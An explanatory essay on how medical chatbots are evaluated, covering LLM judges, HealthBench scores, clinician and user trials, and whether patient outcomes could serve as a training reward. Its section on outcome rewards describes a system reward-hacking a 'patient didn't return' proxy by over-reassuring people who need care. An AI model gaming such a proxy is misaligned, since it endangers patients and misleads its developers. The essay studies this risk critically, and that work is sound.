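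Replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge raised the score to 65.9, but a Gemini judge may be biased toward a system built on Gemini. The two judges also ranked two versions of the system in opposite order. An earlier version wrote much longer answers, averaging 4,383 characters. GPT-5.4 scored it at 61.7, slightly below the final version, while Gemini scored it at 67.7, slightly above. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer who relied on one judge could have kept the version that the other ranked lower.

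The way the test presents a conversation had a larger effect. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user writes more than once, for example to ask what a certain diet is and then request a table of permitted foods. A common evaluation program gives the system only the last message, so it has to make the table without knowing which diet the user means. Providing the whole conversation raised the overall score by 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with another. All the gain came from those 115 tasks, where it must have averaged roughly 23–29 points. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, OpenAI has not documented which method it used at launch.

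Small trial runs can also be misleading. One change to the system appeared to add 3.4 points on 50 tasks but lowered the score by 2.5 points on all 525. Teams that adjust a reward after looking at a few dozen examples could easily make the same mistake.

*InclusionMed* offers a less direct test. Its researchers ran 22 models themselves and reported details for the ten with the highest overall index. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten in all six named specialties, including pediatrics and psychiatry. The researchers also used PhysicianBench, in which a model must find information, place orders and write notes in a simulated records system, and passes a case only if every step is right. Astra came seventh, passing 46 of 100 cases, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 62.

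A developer who chose a model for clinical work by its HealthBench Professional score could have picked one that does noticeably worse at that work. The result doesn't prove that Astra is overfitted to OpenAI's rubrics, because operating a records system is a different skill from writing a reply. Each model also had only one attempt at each case.

An average can also hide large differences between categories. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61.4 on patient communication but only 21.0 on safety and ethics. Of eight kinds of criterion, seven of the ten models scored lowest on gathering and clarifying information, which matters most when a patient has left something out.

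### Clinicians who read the answers

Human reviewers can catch problems that a rubric omits, but the rate of unsafe answers they find depends heavily on who asks the questions and who reads the replies. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 questions from patients about internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics to each of four public chatbots and evaluated all 888 replies.

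| Chatbot | Problematic replies | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21.6% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.2% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Between these two | 13% |

Each model gave 222 replies, so 5% is about 11 unsafe answers and 13% is about 29. These models are now old, and the physicians were looking for failures, so we can infer little from these rates about a typical reply from a current chatbot.

OpenAI reports a far lower rate. Before it released ChatGPT for Clinicians, its physician advisers tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not. The newer model probably explains part of the difference. Clinicians also ask clearer questions than patients do, and these reviewers were advising the company whose product they rated. A physician who asks about something unfamiliar may also miss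 a wrong answer.

If clinicians had a million such conversations in a week, about 4,000 would contain faulty answers even at the lower rate of 0.4%. That rate doesn't distinguish a wrong billing code from a wrong dose.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a comparison between physicians and its models. Physicians with unlimited time and web access, but no AI, wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model missed a warning sign or failed to ask for context less often than the physicians did. This is better evidence than a rubric score because people read the answers. However, OpenAI doesn't state whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

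Blinding matters because a reviewer who expects a chatbot to be careless or brilliant will read its answer differently. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison of general models and specialized clinical tools, 12 US clinicians rated answers without knowing which system had produced them. That guards against favoring a familiar medical product. But with so few raters, one unusually strict or lenient clinician can shift the result. Blinding also works poorly when style reveals the source, such as when a long reply with neat headings is compared with a busy doctor's paragraph.

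Blinded reviewers still only report which answer they prefer, so a review meant to test safety also needs a separate harm rating, like the one on the MOOVE platform, and enough hard cases to reveal rare errors.

### People who have to use the advice

In a trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people ask chatbots medical questions. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from managing at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

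When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Users left important details out of what they told the model, and when it mentioned the right condition, they didn't always recognize it among the other suggestions. Better medical knowledge would have helped little. When tested alone, the model was only 5 points short of naming the right condition every time, while its users scored 60 points lower than it did.

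This is a serious problem for rewards based on complete written cases, because training on such cases improves the part of the process that already worked. To improve the rest, replies would have to earn a higher reward for asking for the missing detail and for making the one important instruction hard to overlook. Both are difficult to score from a single reply.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024 and nearly two years old when the paper appeared. Current models know more, and OpenAI reports that its newer ones are better at seeking context, so the trial can't show how well people would do with a chatbot from late 2026. But the problem was in the conversation rather than in the models' knowledge, so higher scores on fixed questions are no evidence that it has been solved. Repeating the trial with the same scenarios and a current model would test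 this directly.

Trained users such as doctors may do better because they know which details to include and can reject a bad suggestion. In a randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on questions about managing patients than physicians with only their usual resources. The trial used written cases and expert scoring, so it measured the quality of decisions on paper.

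Simulated users are cheaper than volunteers, and developers increasingly rely on them. OpenAI tests its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm using simulated users who respond to the model's messages. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. These conversations can reveal failures that develop over many turns, which a test of one reply would miss. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. A language model writes the simulated user's messages, so that user may describe symptoms clearly and follow every instruction.

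Few tests cover this. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* examined, only 79 involved several rounds of conversation. None of the five benchmarks in the *InclusionMed* index is mainly about helping patients.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York independently tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, within weeks of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. They then compared the urgency recommended in each of the 960 responses with physicians' judgment.

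The product did best on moderately urgent cases and worst on the least and most urgent ones. In 52% of its responses to true emergencies, it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. It recognized textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but it advised some people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to be seen within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

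OpenAI welcomed independent research but replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continually updates the model. The first objection has some force, because a person in a real conversation can answer follow-up questions with details that a prepared case doesn't include. The 960 responses also came from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%.

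However, the Oxford trial suggests that real conversations can make results worse as well as better. Patients can leave out the decisive symptom even when they answer follow-up questions, whereas a prepared case includes it. The company's point about updates is fair, but outsiders can't easily check it because a study takes months to publish, and the model it tested may no longer be in use by then. OpenAI could answer both objections by running the same cases on each new version, with and without follow-up questions, and publishing the results by level of urgency.

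HealthBench might not reveal such a failure, because only about a tenth of its conversations are about emergency referrals. A developer who wants to know whether training has made a model safer in emergencies should separately report the share of emergencies it misses.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check real conversations for factual problems. In June 2026, it reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The company handles billions of health messages a week, so this is a much larger sample than any trial. But a relative fall doesn't show how many errors remain. If the monitors had flagged 1% of responses before, they would still flag 0.29%, or 2.9 million in every billion. A monitor for facts could also miss the ketoacidosis error, because a reply can recommend waiting too long even if every statement in it is true.

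### Evidence from patients

The largest study of this kind in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI built AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Their 2025 report, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not.

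Independent physicians who reviewed the records of a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were free to ignore the warnings. But the reviewers worked from notes, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. OpenAI also helped run the study.

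The patients' own reports were less clear. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for any tool to show a benefit, so this result doesn't mean that the tool did nothing for patients.

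By a rough calculation, researchers would need follow-up reports from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. They would need more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Detecting a 10% reduction in a rarer outcome, such as a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, would take about 1.5 million patients in each group.

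### Could outcomes be the reward?

No patient acts on the answers a policy writes during training, so a developer would have to learn from answers that people did receive. GRPO would not work in its usual form on those answers, because it needs several answers to the same question and each patient gets only one. Answers given to other patients with the same question are not directly comparable, because those patients differ in age and illness, and chance also affects how they fare.

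Learning from single answers is possible in principle, but the signal would be tiny. In the Penda figures, the groups differed by 0.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation of one patient's result was about 20 points, so the noise in a single report is about 40 times as large as the effect. That effect came from comparing care with and without the tool, and the difference between two wordings of the same warning would be much smaller.

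Reinforcement learning also needs variety, because a policy improves by trying different answers, some of which are worse. In a simulation this harms no one, but with patients it would mean giving some people advice that the developer expects to be worse. An ethics board could reasonably allow random variation between answers that experts consider equally good, such as two ways of explaining when to come back, but it should not allow it in whether an answer mentions calling an ambulance.

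The outcomes that are easiest to collect are also proxies. If a developer rewards a system when a patient doesn't return to the clinic within two weeks, the system can earn that reward by treating patients well or by reassuring them so firmly that they stay at home when they should come back. Patients' ratings would reward a pleasant manner. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to manipulate, but so rare that they would provide almost no training signal.

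A more realistic use of outcomes is to test the reward. A developer could take two finished models whose rubric scores differ by 10 points, both safe enough to use, and randomly assign them to consenting users. If people with the higher-scoring model make better decisions about when to seek care, the rubric has measured something that matters. If they don't, the developer should change the rubric before training on it again. Random assignment also avoids the bias that makes ordinary records of care misleading.

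A large developer has enough users to test this. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The developer would also need users' consent and a way to learn what happened to them after the chat, from medical records or by asking them.
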